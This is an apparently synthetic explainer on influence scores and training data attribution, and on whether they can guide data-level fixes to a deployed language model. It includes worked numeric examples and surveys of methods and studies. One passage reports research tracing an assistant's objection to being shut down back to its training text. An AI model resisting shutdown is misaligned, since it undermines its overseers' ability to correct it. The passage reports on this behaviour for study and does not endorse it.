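# Can developers rely on influence scores when fixing a deployed model?

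## Influence scores and the choice between changing the data and patching the model

Training data attribution (attribution, for short) is any method that assigns training examples a share of the responsibility for a machine-learning model's behavior. The idea comes from statisticians in the 1970s who wanted to know which data points were distorting a regression line. Since 2017, researchers have applied it to neural networks, including large language models. One hope is that attribution could show developers which data to change when a model misbehaves.

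Suppose a company's customer-service assistant, built on a language model, keeps telling people that they can return goods within 60 days. The limit is now 30 days, but old support transcripts in the training data still give the previous limit of 60. The fault recurs with different customers and different wordings. (Other recurring faults are odder and harder to trace, such as the goblins that kept appearing in the answers of some OpenAI models.) The company can make a data-level fix by removing, relabelling, rewriting, reweighting or adding training data and then training again. Or it can leave the data alone and apply a heuristic patch, such as a prompt instruction, an output filter or a hand-written rule.

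### What each remedy costs and how far it reaches

A patch takes little work and can go live the same day. The developer adds a line about the 30-day limit to the assistant's standing instructions, or a filter that blocks any answer containing "60 days". If the change makes things worse, the developer can remove it just as quickly. But the filter misses "two months", as well as the same mistake in French. An instruction covers more wordings, though the model may not always follow it. The tendency to make the mistake also stays in the model. The company has to add the patch to every product that uses the model, and the next model it trains on the same transcripts will probably have the same fault.

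A data-level fix changes the training data behind a fault. If it works, it can correct the model's response even to wordings that nobody thought to list, and later models trained on the corrected data benefit too. But it requires a new training run, and how expensive that is depends on where the bad data sit. Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous corpus. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with the answer the developer wants. A company can often afford to redo its fine-tuning, but Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, describe pretraining as "expensive to perform even once". Retraining can also alter behaviour unrelated to the fault, so the developer has to test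 all of it again, which adds further delay. Some of the behaviour lost may be useful, since the assistant may have learned to calm angry customers from the old transcripts.

Some remedies fall between changing the data and patching the model. *DebugLM* (2026) describes how to suppress the effect of one dataset at run time, without retraining. The developer puts a tag naming the suspect dataset at the front of the prompt. The model then gives a standard refusal if the question draws on that dataset, and answers normally otherwise. This is quick, but it works only if the developer has already trained the model to respond to such tags, and a refusal is still not the right answer about returns.

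Changing the data is therefore attractive only if the developer can find the responsible data and has some reason to expect, before retraining, that changing them will help. Influence scores are meant to identify those data and predict the effect of changing them.

### What an influence score estimates

A language model has a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. A training example is one item of the data, such as a passage of text in pretraining or a prompt with its answer in fine-tuning. The loss on an example measures how badly the model does on it. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual text, so more probable text has a lower loss. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly on its own. Training computes gradients on a batch of examples, moves the parameters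 a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. Retraining means repeating this process with changed data, either from the beginning or from a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters saved partway through training.

To trace a fault, the developer first picks a query: the output, or set of outputs, whose causes in the training data are in question. The developer also picks a measure of behaviour on that query, written $f$ below. For the assistant, $f$ could be the loss on the correct answer, "30 days". The leave-one-out effect of a training example $z$ is the actual change in $f$ when the developer retrains the model without $z$:

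$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters after training on everything and $\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training on everything except $z$. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, treat this comparison as an idealised form of attribution that is infeasible for large models, since it needs one training run per example. Chang and colleagues' corpus, for example, contains 365 million examples. Developers can instead retrain on random subsets of the data and fit a score for each example to the results, but Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, say that making these scores accurate may require training tens or hundreds of thousands of models.

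An influence score is a prediction of the change in $f$ that removing the example would cause. The influence function is the formula that computes the score from gradients and curvature, with no retraining at all. It is a classical tool of robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to deep learning. For a training set of $n$ examples it reads:

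$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Assume that training has reached the minimum of the average loss, where the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Removing $z$ takes away its contribution to the average gradient, $\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z,\theta)$, so the remaining gradients no longer cancel and the parameters move to a new minimum. How far they move depends on how sharply the loss curves, so the shift in the parameters is about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of $f$ gives the approximate change in behaviour.

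Each factor has a plain meaning:

- $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is the example's gradient, which describes how the example pushes on the parameters. The push is strong when the model fits the example badly, so outliers tend to get large scores.
- $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how the average training loss curves in every direction. Its inverse turns a push into a movement. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training examples: where they hold the parameters firmly in place, removing one example moves little, and where the surface is flat the same push carries the parameters a long way.
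- $\nabla f(\theta)$ is the query gradient. It picks out the part of the movement that matters for the behaviour in question. An example can shift the parameters a good deal and still score near zero, because the shift leaves the answer about returns alone.
- $\frac{1}{n}$ is the weight of a single example in the average. The larger the dataset, the less one removal does.

The meaning of a score's sign depends on the choice of $f$. If $f$ is the loss on the correct answer, a negative score means that removing the example should lower the loss, so the example is a suspect. If $f$ is the loss on the faulty answer, the suspects have positive scores, since the developer wants to make that answer less likely. Sign conventions also differ between papers. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) defines influence by giving the example more weight, which reverses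 the sign. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) also starts from adding an example, and notes that adding and removing an example have equal and opposite effects at this level of approximation. Many papers also omit the $\frac{1}{n}$, which rescales every score equally without changing the ranking.

### A worked example with four numbers

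For example, a model might have a single parameter and make the same prediction for every input. Its training data are the labels 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on a label is half the squared error. The mean minimizes the average loss, so the model predicts 4. The query is a case whose true value is 2, so its loss is half of $(4-2)^2$, which is 2.

The label 10 looks like a mistake. When the developer removes it and retrains, the model predicts the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2. The query loss drops from 2 to 0, so the leave-one-out effect is −2.

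The influence formula uses the gradient of half the squared error, which is the prediction minus the label. For the label 10, this is $4 - 10 = -6$. The Hessian is 1 everywhere. The predicted shift in the parameter is therefore $\frac{1}{4} \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5$, which puts the new prediction at 2.5 instead of the actual 2. The query gradient is $4 - 2 = 2$, so the influence score is $2 \times (-1.5) = -3$. The predicted fall in the loss is 3, but the actual fall is 2. A fall of 3 would leave a loss of −1, which is impossible because squared error cannot be negative.

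The same calculation for the other labels gives:

| Label removed | Influence score | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +1.56 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.72 |
| 10 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

All four scores have the correct sign and are in the correct order, but their sizes are wrong. The formula uses the curvature of the full dataset even though one of the four examples has been removed, which makes the predicted shift too small. It also approximates the curved query loss with a straight line, which here makes the predicted fall in loss too large. A neural network adds further sources of error, such as training that stops before it reaches a minimum. These scores would serve a developer well for choosing which label to check first, but not for estimating how much of the fault will go away.

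Koh and Liang give a more realistic case of debugging. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model, on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which of them would return to hospital within 30 days. Before training, they deleted 20 of the 24 children under ten from the training data, choosing only children who had not returned. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model then misjudged many of the children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. The influence scores for one misjudged child did reveal it, since the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next examples on the list. Developers hope for this kind of result, but the formula is known to work well for this kind of model. Deleting the four flagged children would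 also have been a poor repair, because the training set needed the 20 missing children, and influence scores cover only examples that are in the training set.

### The main families of methods

The formula is hard to use on a large network because the Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. A model with a billion parameters would have a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, and Zhu and Cangelosi report that the computation needed to invert it grows as the cube of the number of parameters. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, divide the field into methods that retrain and methods that compare gradients. Nearly all the methods that developers might apply to language models compare gradients, and they differ mainly in how they handle the Hessian and the history of the training run.

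Influence functions with approximate curvature use the same formula but simplify the Hessian. The best-known approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters. They studied only pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned, and searched a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

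Gradient similarity methods don't need the Hessian. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, takes the dot product of the example's gradient and the query gradient at several checkpoints, then adds the results, weighted by training step size. A large positive total means that training on the example reduced the query loss. Leave-one-out instead measures the effect of removing the example. If the data contain two copies of an old transcript, the leave-one-out effect of either copy may be close to zero because the other remains, but TracIn still assigns influence to both.

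Projected gradients make the problem smaller. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which compresses it to a short list of numbers while roughly preserving how gradients compare with one another. It then applies a curvature correction to the short lists. Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers. They used it to search all 160 billion tokens (word fragments) of an 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining data. Developers can store the compressed gradients and reuse them for the next fault without processing the corpus again.

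The remaining methods follow the whole training run, so they don't need to assume that training reached a minimum. SOURCE, from Bae and colleagues, divides the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as steady within each. It needs only a few checkpoints (six in their experiments) and can distinguish the stages of a model that was pretrained and then fine-tuned. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) doesn't make this simplification and differentiates back through every update. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) estimates that one such calculation takes about as much compute as training itself. With the compute for one retraining run, a developer can therefore predict the effect of removing any subset of the data, but only for one query.

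### The argument for acting on the scores

Suppose the developer has computed scores for the returns fault and has a list of transcripts at the top of the ranking. The case for changing those transcripts and training again rests on four premises:

1. The score predicts the effect of a data change.
2. The prediction holds for the next training run.
3. The change that the score describes is the change that the developer will make.
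4. The result is worth more than what cheaper searches and patches deliver.

A developer who deletes the thousand highest-scoring examples without reading them needs all four premises to hold. The predictions don't need to be accurate if the developer instead uses the scores only to choose which transcripts to read, judges each one, and tests the fix in a small pilot retraining.

How well a score predicts depends on the method and the length of the run. Accuracy is usually measured by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and observed effects when models are retrained on many random subsets of the data. An LDS of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they agree no better than chance. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the data of a small image classifier and reached an LDS of 0.96 with MAGIC, against 0.25 for earlier methods.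 On a 2-billion-parameter language model trained on instruction data, they reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. This accuracy does not carry over to long runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to small language models learning arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of about 30,000 steps, the calculation overflowed, and after they stabilised it the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. Over windows of 100 steps, on a somewhat larger model, it was 0.86 to 0.99. On this evidence, the first premise is much safer for a short fine-tuning run than for pretraining.

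Even an accurate influence score can reflect the wrong feature of an example. *Under the Influence* (2026) raises the possibility that an example scores highly because it shares a feature with the query that merely occurs alongside the behaviour of interest. For instance, a transcript might rank near the top because it opens with the same greeting as the faulty answer, even though it has nothing to do with the 60 days.

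The second premise matters because a data-level fix always involves a new training run. Models trained on identical data still vary from run to run because of their random starting parameters, the order of the data and other chance factors. Ilyas and Engstrom get their high figures by holding these fixed. They predict how one specific model would have turned out with different data, which they distinguish from predicting a newly trained model. Their setting matches that of a developer who can rerun training with the same starting point and data order, but most new releases change more than that. When Lee and colleagues compared scores for the same blocks of text across runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09, so the rankings had almost nothing in common. However, the same kinds of data dominated the extremes of the rankings.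 A finding about old support transcripts as a group may therefore hold in the next run even when a finding about one particular transcript does not.

As for the third premise, the formula estimates the effect of removing one example by extrapolating from a tiny change in its weight. Developers remove examples by the hundred, rewrite them, or add new ones. Koh and Liang already listed the effect of a whole group, such as all the patients from one hospital, as an open question. In the arithmetic models' training data, problems with step-by-step solutions were equally over-represented among the most harmful 5% of blocks and the most helpful 5%, at more than twice their share of the whole corpus. A developer who looked only at the harmful blocks might drop the whole category. When Lee and colleagues did so, the model solved none of 200 test problems, against 148 after a random deletion of the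 same size.

The last premise is about alternatives to influence scores. A heuristic search is any other way of finding suspect data that takes little compute, such as keyword matching, text similarity or asking a language model to judge examples. Chang and colleagues found that a classical keyword method was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a given fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the model's prediction. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods on three practical tasks, including filtering toxic data. No method won on all three, and simpler baselines were competitive enough to make the choice a trade-off. For the returns fault, a keyword search is hard to beat, since the developer can look for "60 days" in the transcripts. Influence scores are more promising when the fault has no telltale wording. Grosse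 and colleagues traced an answer in which an assistant objects to being shut down, and the most influential passage for their largest model came from a novel in which a spaceship's crew say goodbye to their computer. Few developers would have thought to search for that passage, and it is not obvious that they should delete it.

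## Which fix, which failure and how much data the score should describe

The basic influence score describes how deleting one example affects one measure of behaviour, but the company with the outdated returns policy probably wants a different change. It may want to correct the old transcripts instead of deleting them, it wants the model to stop stating the wrong limit in any wording, and it will have to change hundreds of transcripts at once. A developer can adapt the score to each of these needs, but has to decide on the change before computing anything.

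### Removing, relabelling, upweighting and adding

Every data-level fix implies a counterfactual, a comparison between the current model and the one that different data would have produced. The same example can look useful under one counterfactual and harmful under another. In the worked example with four numbers, the model predicted the mean of the labels 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4, for a query whose true value is 2. Suppose the developer now wonders what to do about the label 3:

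| Change to the data | New prediction | Change in query loss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 3 | 4.33 | +0.72 |
| Correct the 3 to a 1 | 3.50 | −0.88 |
| Count the 3 twice | 3.80 | −0.38 |
| Keep the 3 and add a new label of 1 | 3.40 | −1.02 |

Judged by the effect of removing it, the 3 is a helpful example that the developer should leave alone. But if somebody typed 3 where they meant 1, correcting the error cuts the loss by more than 40%, because a 1 lowers the prediction more than a 3 does. Testing removal misses this gain because it puts nothing in the 3's place.

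To score a correction, the developer therefore needs the gradient of the corrected example $z'$ as well as that of the original:

$$\text{score}(z \to z') = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\left[\nabla L(z,\theta) - \nabla L(z',\theta)\right]$$

For the 3 and the 1, the gradients are $4-3=1$ and $4-1=3$, so the predicted shift in the parameter is $\frac{1}{4}(1-3) = -0.5$. This matches the actual move from 4 to 3.5, because the correction doesn't change the number of examples or the curvature. In a language model the curvature would change too, but the calculation is no harder, because the developer only has to change "60 days" to "30 days" in a transcript and compute one more gradient. The text before the edit has the same loss in both versions, so a greeting at the top mostly cancels out of the score.

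Upweighting means counting an example more heavily in training. For a slight increase in weight, the developer can reuse the removal score with its sign reversed, but this becomes inaccurate for large increases. The label 2 has a removal score of +1, so by this estimate nine extra copies would reduce the loss by 9, which is more than the starting loss of 2. Retraining with all ten copies gives a prediction of 2.62 and reduces the loss by 1.81.

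A developer can score new data only after someone has collected or written them. The developer can then compute a new example's gradient and treat it like a training example whose weight is increased from zero. The resulting scores can rank candidates, such as records that might replace the children missing from Koh and Liang's hospital data.

For the returns assistant, the choice of fix matters because the old transcripts contain many examples of how to handle a return, as well as the old limit. Deleting the transcripts would remove those examples, but rewriting them would not. A transcript with a large removal score might therefore be worth rewriting but not deleting.

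### Building the query

The developer also has to turn the failure into a number, $f$. Two candidates are the loss on an answer and the probability of that answer. For a single answer, both give the same ranking of training examples, apart from the sign, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. The rankings differ when the developer averages over several answers. With the loss, a rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%. With the probability, the smaller rise barely changes the average, which is usually what a developer wants if the aim is to change what customers see.

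Both measures have a weakness in common. A transcript can raise the probability of "60 days" merely by making the model more inclined to give a number of days when somebody asks about returns. That would raise the probability of "30 days" as well. A contrast between the bad answer and the good one takes out this shared part:

$$f = \log p(\text{“60 days”}) - \log p(\text{“30 days”})$$

If removing a general transcript about returns would lower both terms by 0.3, its score on the contrast is zero. If removing an old-policy transcript would lower the first term by 0.3 and raise the second by 0.1, its score is −0.4, which makes it a suspected cause of the error. The two answers should be identical apart from the limit, or the contrast will also reflect differences in tone and length. The contrast also gives the developer a target, which is to bring $f$ below zero, because $f$ is positive whenever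 the wrong answer is the likelier of the two.

People who use explanations of machine-learning models seem to want to know why a model gave one output rather than another. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) quotes a doctor whose software highlights the regions of a lung scan behind a diagnosis. The highlighting did not help the doctor understand why the diagnosis was a collapsed part of the lung and not fluid around it. The doctor was describing highlighting, not influence scores, but ranking training scans by their influence on the chosen diagnosis alone would not explain this either.

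A single faulty answer is also a narrow basis for a fix, because its most influential examples may reflect that customer's phrasing as much as the returns policy. The developer can collect fifty faulty answers with different wordings and average their query gradients. Because the influence formula is linear in the query gradient, one pass over the training data then gives each example's average score, and the effects of particular wordings tend to cancel out. The answers have to share a cause, though. If half come from old transcripts and half from a badly worded web page, the average may not show either source clearly.

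Ai2, which develops the open Olmo models, describes a failure defined by a whole suite of refusal tests. After developers trained Olmo on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, the model became more capable in general but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. Researchers at the company Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred response went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. Because each training example contrasts two responses, the developer can also fix a pair by swapping its responses instead of removing it.

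The developer can build another query from behaviour that should stay the same, such as calm replies to angry customers. A transcript that scores badly on the returns query and close to zero on this one is a better candidate for deletion than one that scores strongly on both. If the developer has stored the gradients, the extra query takes little computation.

### What developers chose when offered the options

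Most research on attribution has focused on how removing one example affects the loss on one query. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) asked whether this is what practitioners need. They began with ten interviews, including the one with the doctor. Six of the interviewees built machine-learning systems and four used them, in fields such as health care, personnel and self-driving cars. None of the ten had heard of attribution, but the developers spent much of their time on data and blamed it for most bugs. One mentioned outdated records that nobody had cleaned out, the same problem the returns assistant has. Another said that a single example was unlikely to be informative in a large dataset, and wanted to see relevant data at a "collection level".

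The researchers then surveyed 31 people with experience of developing models. Each worked through two mock debugging tasks, one for an app that identifies birds and one for a tool that recommends whether to approve loans. Participants saw a misclassified case next to a panel of relevant training examples, and could adjust three settings:

- the action: removing the examples, changing their labels to the next most likely class, or giving them ten times the weight
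- the measure: the loss, the probability of the true class, or the probability of the predicted class
- the number of examples, from one to ten

Participants submitted the combination they found most useful for understanding the error. The researchers could not predict what new data a participant would want to add, so they used upweighting as a stand-in for adding data.

Across both tasks, 39% of the choices were for upweighting, 38% for removal and 23% for changing labels, and these differences were not statistically significant. Loss was the most common measure at 48%, but this preference was not significant either. The loan task has only two classes, so a rise in one probability is an equal fall in the other, and the choice between them means little. The only clear preference was for the number of examples. About 64% of the choices were for ten, the largest group on offer. Nobody chose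 a single example, so nobody chose the classic setting of removing one example and measuring the loss. Eleven choices were for removing a group and measuring the loss.

The written comments help explain the spread, because participants picked an action to suit their own theory of the error. Those who suspected wrong labels wanted to remove or correct examples, while those who thought the training images too uniform wanted more varied ones. They liked groups because they could check a theory against ten examples but not against one, though they wanted the group small enough to look through. Some tried every option and submitted the one that improved overall accuracy most, and some worried that changing too many examples would alter the model's reasoning about everything else. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers need to know a change will leave the model's other behaviour broadly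 consistent.

This evidence is modest. The researchers recruited the interviewees from their own network and found the survey participants through contacts and social media. The survey collected only about 60 choices, so it could easily miss a real preference for one action over another. The tasks were imaginary, some participants found the interface confusing, and the models were small classifiers. The bird model had 300 training images and got 57% of test images right. The largest group offered was ten, so the results also don't show whether people would have preferred twenty or two hundred. A person can read a group of ten, but a developer may have to change a far larger group to repair a language model.

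### Why single scores do not add up

To build their mock-up, Nguyen and colleagues retrained the models without each training example in turn and picked the ten with the strongest effects. They then measured the group's effect by removing all ten together and retraining again, because adding up the individual effects can give the wrong answer.

In the four-number example, removing both the 10 and the 3 leaves 1 and 2, whose mean is 1.5, so the prediction falls by 2.5. Removing only the 10 lowers it by 2, and removing only the 3 raises it by 0.33. These two exact effects add up to a fall of about 1.67, a third less than the actual fall. The influence formula predicts a fall of only 1.25. All three totals come from the same gradients, −6 for the 10 and +1 for the 3, which sum to −5. Dividing this sum by the four original examples gives the formula's prediction, dividing by the three left after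 a single removal gives the sum of the separate effects, and dividing by the two left after the joint removal gives the actual fall.

In a dataset of millions, dividing by $n$ instead of slightly less than $n$ makes a trivial difference, but the same error can be large for one particular behaviour. If the developer deletes nearly all the transcripts that mention the returns limit, few examples remain to constrain the model's answer. The influence formula still treats the deleted transcripts as constraints, so it predicts too small a change.

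Redundancy is the most important case of this. Suppose that 1,000 transcripts mention the limit, 900 giving 60 days and 100 giving 30, and that the assistant's probability of saying "60 days" equals the share of transcripts that say it, 90%. Deleting one 60-day transcript lowers the probability by about 0.01 percentage points. Deleting 800 of them lowers it to 50%, a fall of 40 points, although the 800 individual effects add up to only about 8. If the developer tests a fix by deleting 500, the probability is still 80%, and the developer could easily conclude that the transcripts were not to blame.

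With the same numbers, the size of a fix depends on its type. To bring the probability down to 50%, the developer can delete 800 old transcripts, rewrite 400, or give the 100 correct ones nine times their weight. To get it below 1% by deletion, the developer has to find 899 of the 900, because there are so few correct transcripts to offset the old ones. A real network does not follow proportions this neatly. Still, a ranking could correctly put a hundred of the responsible transcripts at the top and not yield a fix, because the developer needs to find nearly all of them. The top of the list may be more useful as a clue to what the others have in common.

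*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) provides some evidence of redundancy in language models. When models, including the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, were trained further to make them forget particular facts, those that had appeared often in pretraining were harder to remove than rare ones. This is not the same as retraining without the data, but the result fits the idea that many passages support a common fact.

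Examples in a group can also have opposite effects. In the example above, the 3 lowers the prediction while the 10 raises it. A group score near zero might therefore mean that nothing in the group affects the query, or that strong effects in opposite directions cancel. Lee and colleagues' step-by-step arithmetic problems were mixed in this way, and deleting the whole category ruined the model's arithmetic. Before acting on a group, the developer should check the spread of its scores and split the group if it contains many strong scores of both signs.

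The direct solution would be to score groups instead of single examples. *GUDA* (2026), a method for image generators, defines a group's effect as the difference between the full model and one retrained without that group, and estimates it by making the model unlearn the group. *GUDA* requires the developer to name the groups in advance. Searching for the most influential group would mean training an exponentially large number of models, as *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2024) points out. Even the 300 bird images contain about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible groups of ten. In practice, developers either combine the examples with the highest single scores, which can miss redundant data, or start from groups that already make sense, such as all the transcripts from one year.

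### When removing a whole source changes little

Research on image generators suggests that such a group may need to include more than everything from one source. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They measured how much a generated image changes when one unit of data is left out of the model's training data. Depending on the dataset, a unit was a single picture, all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist.

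Retraining a model for every unit would have taken too much computation, so the researchers built models that make exact removal fast. Each model is an ensemble of smaller diffusion models trained on different parts of the data, and its output is the average of theirs. Each unit is assigned to a different combination of the same number of components. To remove an artist, the researchers switch off all the components trained on that artist's work. No two artists share a combination, so for every other artist, at least one component trained on their work remains. The number of components needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. For example, twelve components offer 924 combinations of six, which would be enough for one of their datasets, with 744 artists.

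For each generated image, Dai and Gifford removed each unit in turn, regenerated the image from the same noise, and recorded the largest change. They did this for 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images. The largest change shrank as the training set grew, whether they compared pixels or meaning. For one picture generated by a model trained on 1,336 artworks, the most similar training image was a 15th-century painting that may be by Robert Campin. Removing Campin's work changed the picture considerably. For another picture, from a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the most similar training image was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the picture largely unchanged.

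The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. They trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on small sets of handwritten digits, leaving out one image each time, and found the same trend between 256 and 1,024 images. They also divided the digits into 96 random parts and removed one part at a time, which kept the share of data removed constant. The effect still shrank as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images, even though each part grew from about three images to about 85. Random parts are easily redundant because the other 95 contain plenty of similar digits. The results for people and artists are more informative because the images in each of those groups have something in common.

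"Unattributable" is a strong word for most of these results, which generally show a small effect rather than none. When the researchers restricted pixels to black and white, so that an exact match was possible, only 14 of 3,731 generated digits stayed identical whichever training image they removed. Their explanation, that the features behind an output are spread redundantly across the dataset, is a conjecture. They tested removing one unit at a time, and say that their findings do not rule out attribution to larger groups. *When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's announcement of the study, calls it an open question whether language models behave the same way.

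If they do, a developer with a large training set should not expect to repair a common behaviour by removing one document, or even one contributor's data. For the returns fault, it would probably be wrong to score a single support agent's transcripts together, because every other agent quoted the same limit. It would be better to score together all the transcripts from before the policy change. Rare faults may be different, since a large model can still reproduce an individual training image, though only in about one in a million outputs.

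Developers can also plan for removal when they build a model. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) describes image models with a shared base and a separate component for each data source, such as an artist's portfolio. Removing a source gives exactly the images that a model rebuilt without it would have produced, and mainly changes the images that relied on that source. This exactness applies to whole sources, and the approach does not help with a model already trained in the usual way.

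### Scoring categories instead of documents

For a language model's pretraining data, the natural group may be much larger than a single source. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used attribution to find which kinds of text support social reasoning in OLMo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They considered the scores of individual documents too noisy, so they sorted the pretraining corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 bins such as "literature, customer support" or "politics, documentation". They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, about 5.7 million in total, scored them with TrackStar and averaged the scores within each bin. Averaging 10,000 scores makes the error a hundred times smaller if the errors are independent, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the documents in a bin share.

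The queries were four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of social science and of science and technology. SocialIQA's scores across the bins correlated with those of the other three benchmarks at 0.22 at most. The bin for customer-support text about literature had the strongest supporting score for SocialIQA, but its scores for the other three indicated that it hurt performance. Going by these scores, a developer who removed that bin to improve the model's grasp of science would damage its social reasoning.

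How the researchers grouped the queries also mattered. When they compared questions the model got right with those it got wrong, the same bin was most associated with correct answers on both reasoning benchmarks and with errors on both knowledge benchmarks. Averaging over all of a benchmark's questions can hide this sort of difference.

Matlin and colleagues checked the scores by unlearning, which means training the model further so that it gets worse at predicting chosen documents while keeping its other abilities. Within each of the 24 topics, they made the model unlearn the 200 documents with the strongest supporting scores for a benchmark, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from unlearning 200 random documents on the same topic. They repeated each comparison with three random seeds. The median differences, as Matlin and colleagues give them on the project's website, were:

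| Benchmark | Extra accuracy lost by unlearning high-scoring documents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only SocialIQA gives a clear positive result, and on ARC-Challenge the random documents did slightly more damage. The check also tests the ranking of single documents within a topic, which the researchers had set out to avoid relying on, whereas the main analysis uses 576 bins. Nobody unlearned the whole literature and customer-support bin and compared the effect with that of unlearning another bin. Unlearning is also only a substitute for retraining.

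Matlin and colleagues also tested whether it helps to confine the unlearning to one topic. They measured selectivity as the ratio of the damage on the intended benchmark to the average damage on the other three. Restricting the documents to each benchmark's highest-scoring topic did not improve selectivity on any of the three benchmarks they could assess. For SocialIQA, the ratio was 8.6 with the restriction and 14.4 without it. Choosing topics after small trial runs gave better results for some benchmarks but not all, which is a reason to run a pilot before committing to a category, even one with a very high score.

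Developers can use the bins to sample some kinds of text more often and others less, which is practical at the scale of pretraining. But a bin's average score describes a typical document, and the effect of dropping the bin also depends on how many documents it holds. The largest bin in this corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so dropping a small bin with an extreme average may have less effect than dropping a huge one with a mild average. The map is also specific to its corpus. When the researchers repeated the analysis on two models trained on other data, unlearning again had selective effects, but the pattern of bins was different. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) warns against reading the results as a recipe, such as adding literature to improve social reasoning. The scoring and unlearning together took about 37,000 hours on high-end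 graphics processors, which is reasonable for a developer planning the next pretraining run but not for a company that needs to correct a returns policy.

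## Why a score can differ from the effect of retraining

The company with the outdated returns policy can now compute a score for each transcript or group of transcripts, but the score relies on several approximations to estimate the effect of retraining without them. In the worked example with four numbers, the only errors came from treating a full removal as a small change, because the model had one parameter and was exactly at its minimum. Using a language model introduces other errors, and some of them change what the score estimates.

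### From two training runs to one printed number

The leave-one-out effect is the difference between two complete training runs. The influence formula starts from the finished model and estimates how far its parameters would move if one example were given no weight. For the four numbers this makes no difference, because every run ends at the mean. But a neural network has many sets of parameters that fit the data about equally well, and a new run may end at a different one. The formula describes only movement close to the current parameters.

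The influence formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum. Developers usually stop earlier, to save compute or to keep the model from memorising its data. Suppose training on the labels 1, 2, 3 and 10 stops when the prediction has risen to 3, on its way to 4. If the developer deletes the label 3 and trains until the prediction settles, it rises to 4.33. The prediction would have reached 4 without the deletion, so only the last 0.33 is due to the missing label. The influence formula, applied at the stopping point, gives a score of zero because the model fits the label 3 perfectly there.

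The inverse of the Hessian causes more trouble. In a large network most directions are almost flat, so dividing by their curvature gives enormous movements. Other directions curve downwards, which reverses the sign. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, report a most negative curvature of about −5 for an image classifier. Its training objective included a term that adds a little positive curvature, but only about 0.0001. Tools therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, a related measure of curvature that is never negative for the usual losses. They also add a constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction:

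$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

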